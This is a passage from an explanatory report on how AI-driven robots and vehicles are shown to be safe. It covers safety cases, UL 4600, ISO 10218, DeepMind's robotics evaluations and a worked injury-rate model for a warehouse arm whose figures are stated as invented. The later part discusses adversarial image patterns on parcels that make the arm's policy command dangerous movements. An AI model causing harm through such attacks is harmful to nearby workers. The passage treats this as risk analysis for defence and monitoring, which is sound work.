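The UN rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative said in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument made up of claims, reasoning and evidence. It is well suited to justifying the premise that test results predict performance in use, but a company can also fill one with weak evidence. In May, guidance on what evidence to provide was still in draft, and a revised version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

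Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It also objected that the comparison with a competent and careful human driver means little until regulators specify how to measure it, and that crash counts can't support an informed evaluation without the number of miles driven, a measure of exposure. Both objections are sound. The United States may not adopt the rules, however. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries can decline to incorporate a technical regulation if they give written notice of the reason.

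### Voluntary standards and robot arms

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020, is also built around a safety case. It prescribes no particular road test and sets no pass mark, but it requires independent assessment. Companies must also monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that an assumption in the safety case was wrong. For instance, a company that assumed its simulator was accurate to within five percentage points could keep checking this against results from use.

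The main international standard for industrial arms is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It relies heavily on protective functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed and contact force when people are near. If a controller enforces a force limit whatever the policy commands, the company doesn't have to predict every command, but it must show that the limit works and is low enough. A limit that is safe for an empty gripper may not be safe for one holding a knife. The standard also gives no method for establishing whether a VLA model's results in simulation predict its behaviour at a customer's site.

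### Google DeepMind's evaluations

Google DeepMind's reports on its Gemini Robotics models, which include VLA models, cover some of the steps from test to use. In its 2025 report *Gemini Robotics*, the company relies mainly on conventional controllers to handle hazards such as collisions and excessive force. For the models themselves, it concentrates on semantic safety, or whether an action is sensible in its context. A robot may move perfectly and still do harm by serving peanuts to somebody with an allergy. The company tests semantic safety with ASIMOV, a collection of questions about images and written situations, some based on hospital injury reports.

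Good answers are evidence that a model can recognise a danger, but they are a model-level result, like a detector's labels. A model that correctly answers that a knife shouldn't point at a person may still point it at one, and only a rollout can show whether it does.

Another report from the company, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, also from 2025, tests a world model built from Veo, a video generator. The researchers compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks, far more real trials than most such comparisons use. They conclude that the model can predict which versions do better and which kinds of change to a scene harm performance most. They also used it to search for unsafe behaviour.

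A claim about injuries would also need estimates of how often a customer's robot would meet a dangerous situation and how often a wrong movement would hurt somebody. Neither report gives these estimates, so a customer couldn't derive an injury rate from the reports. They are still useful for improving the models and choosing between versions.

### A safety claim for a warehouse arm

Suppose that a company wants to make this claim: "In the packing cells at this warehouse, with the current software, the arm causes fewer than one injury that needs medical treatment per million hours of operation." A VLA model controls the arm, and a separate controller, which doesn't use the camera, limits its speed and force. The injury rate is

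$$\text{injuries per hour} = \sum_c r(c)\;P(D\mid c)\;P(U\mid D,c)\;P(I\mid U,c).$$

Here $r(c)$ is the number of times per hour that a worker comes within reach under condition $c$. $D$ means that the policy commands a dangerous movement, $U$ that the controller fails to stop it, and $I$ that it injures the worker. The figures in this table are invented:

| Condition | Approaches per hour | Dangerous command | Controller fails | Injury | Injuries per million hours |
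|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar parcels | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar packaging | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Computed pattern in view | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The total is about 0.3, so the claim looks true with room to spare. Each column needs evidence of its own:

| Quantity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Approaches per hour | Sensor logs from this warehouse, covering all shifts and seasons |
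| Dangerous commands, ordinary conditions | Real trials with a dummy in the worker's place, and simulated trials corrected with paired real ones |
| Dangerous commands, computed pattern | A search for damaging patterns, then new real trials with the worst one and with a plain card |
| Controller failures | Thousands of dangerous commands sent on purpose, with nobody nearby |
| Injuries | Measurements of force and pressure on a dummy, including with the objects that the arm carries |

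By the formula used for mileage, 300 real trials with unfamiliar packaging would support a limit of 1% if none produced a dangerous command. A limit of 0.1% for familiar parcels would require 3,000 trials, also with no dangerous commands. The company can run fewer real trials by using a simulator, but only if paired trials show that the simulator predicts dangerous movements. A simulator that predicts whether the arm packs the parcel may not help, because the arm can swing past someone's head and still complete the task.

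If the company multiplies three upper limits, each with 95% confidence, it can be sure of only 85% confidence in the product. For the multiplication to be valid, the controller's failure rate must also be measured on the kinds of command that the policy gives when it goes wrong, because a controller that reliably stops fast movements may let a slow push through.

The figure for the computed pattern is the least certain in the table. Parcels come from strangers, so anyone who can post one can put a pattern in front of the camera, and nobody can tell from past logs how many people will want to. Averaged over all hours, the pattern adds almost nothing to the injury rate. But in a cell where somebody keeps it in view, workers still approach twice an hour, and the rate is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 \times 0.1$ injuries per hour, or 100 per million hours, which is 100 times the claimed limit. The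 company could state openly that the claim excludes deliberate attacks. If it wants the claim to cover a cell under attack, it could improve the controller until fewer than one dangerous command in 100,000 gets through. That would require far more testing of the controller but no prediction about attackers.

Once the arms are in use, the company can check its predictions. With 200 arms each running 4,000 hours a year, it would take almost four years without an injury to confirm the claimed rate directly. Dangerous commands that the controller stops are much more frequent, and the controller can log them. The table implies about 0.003 per arm per hour, or 46 a week across the fleet. If the log contained 90 in the first week, the excess would be very unlikely to be chance, and the company would know its trials had underestimated the danger. The log can't test the figure for computed patterns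 until somebody uses one, so the company would have to keep searching for new patterns and repeat the trials after each change to the policy.
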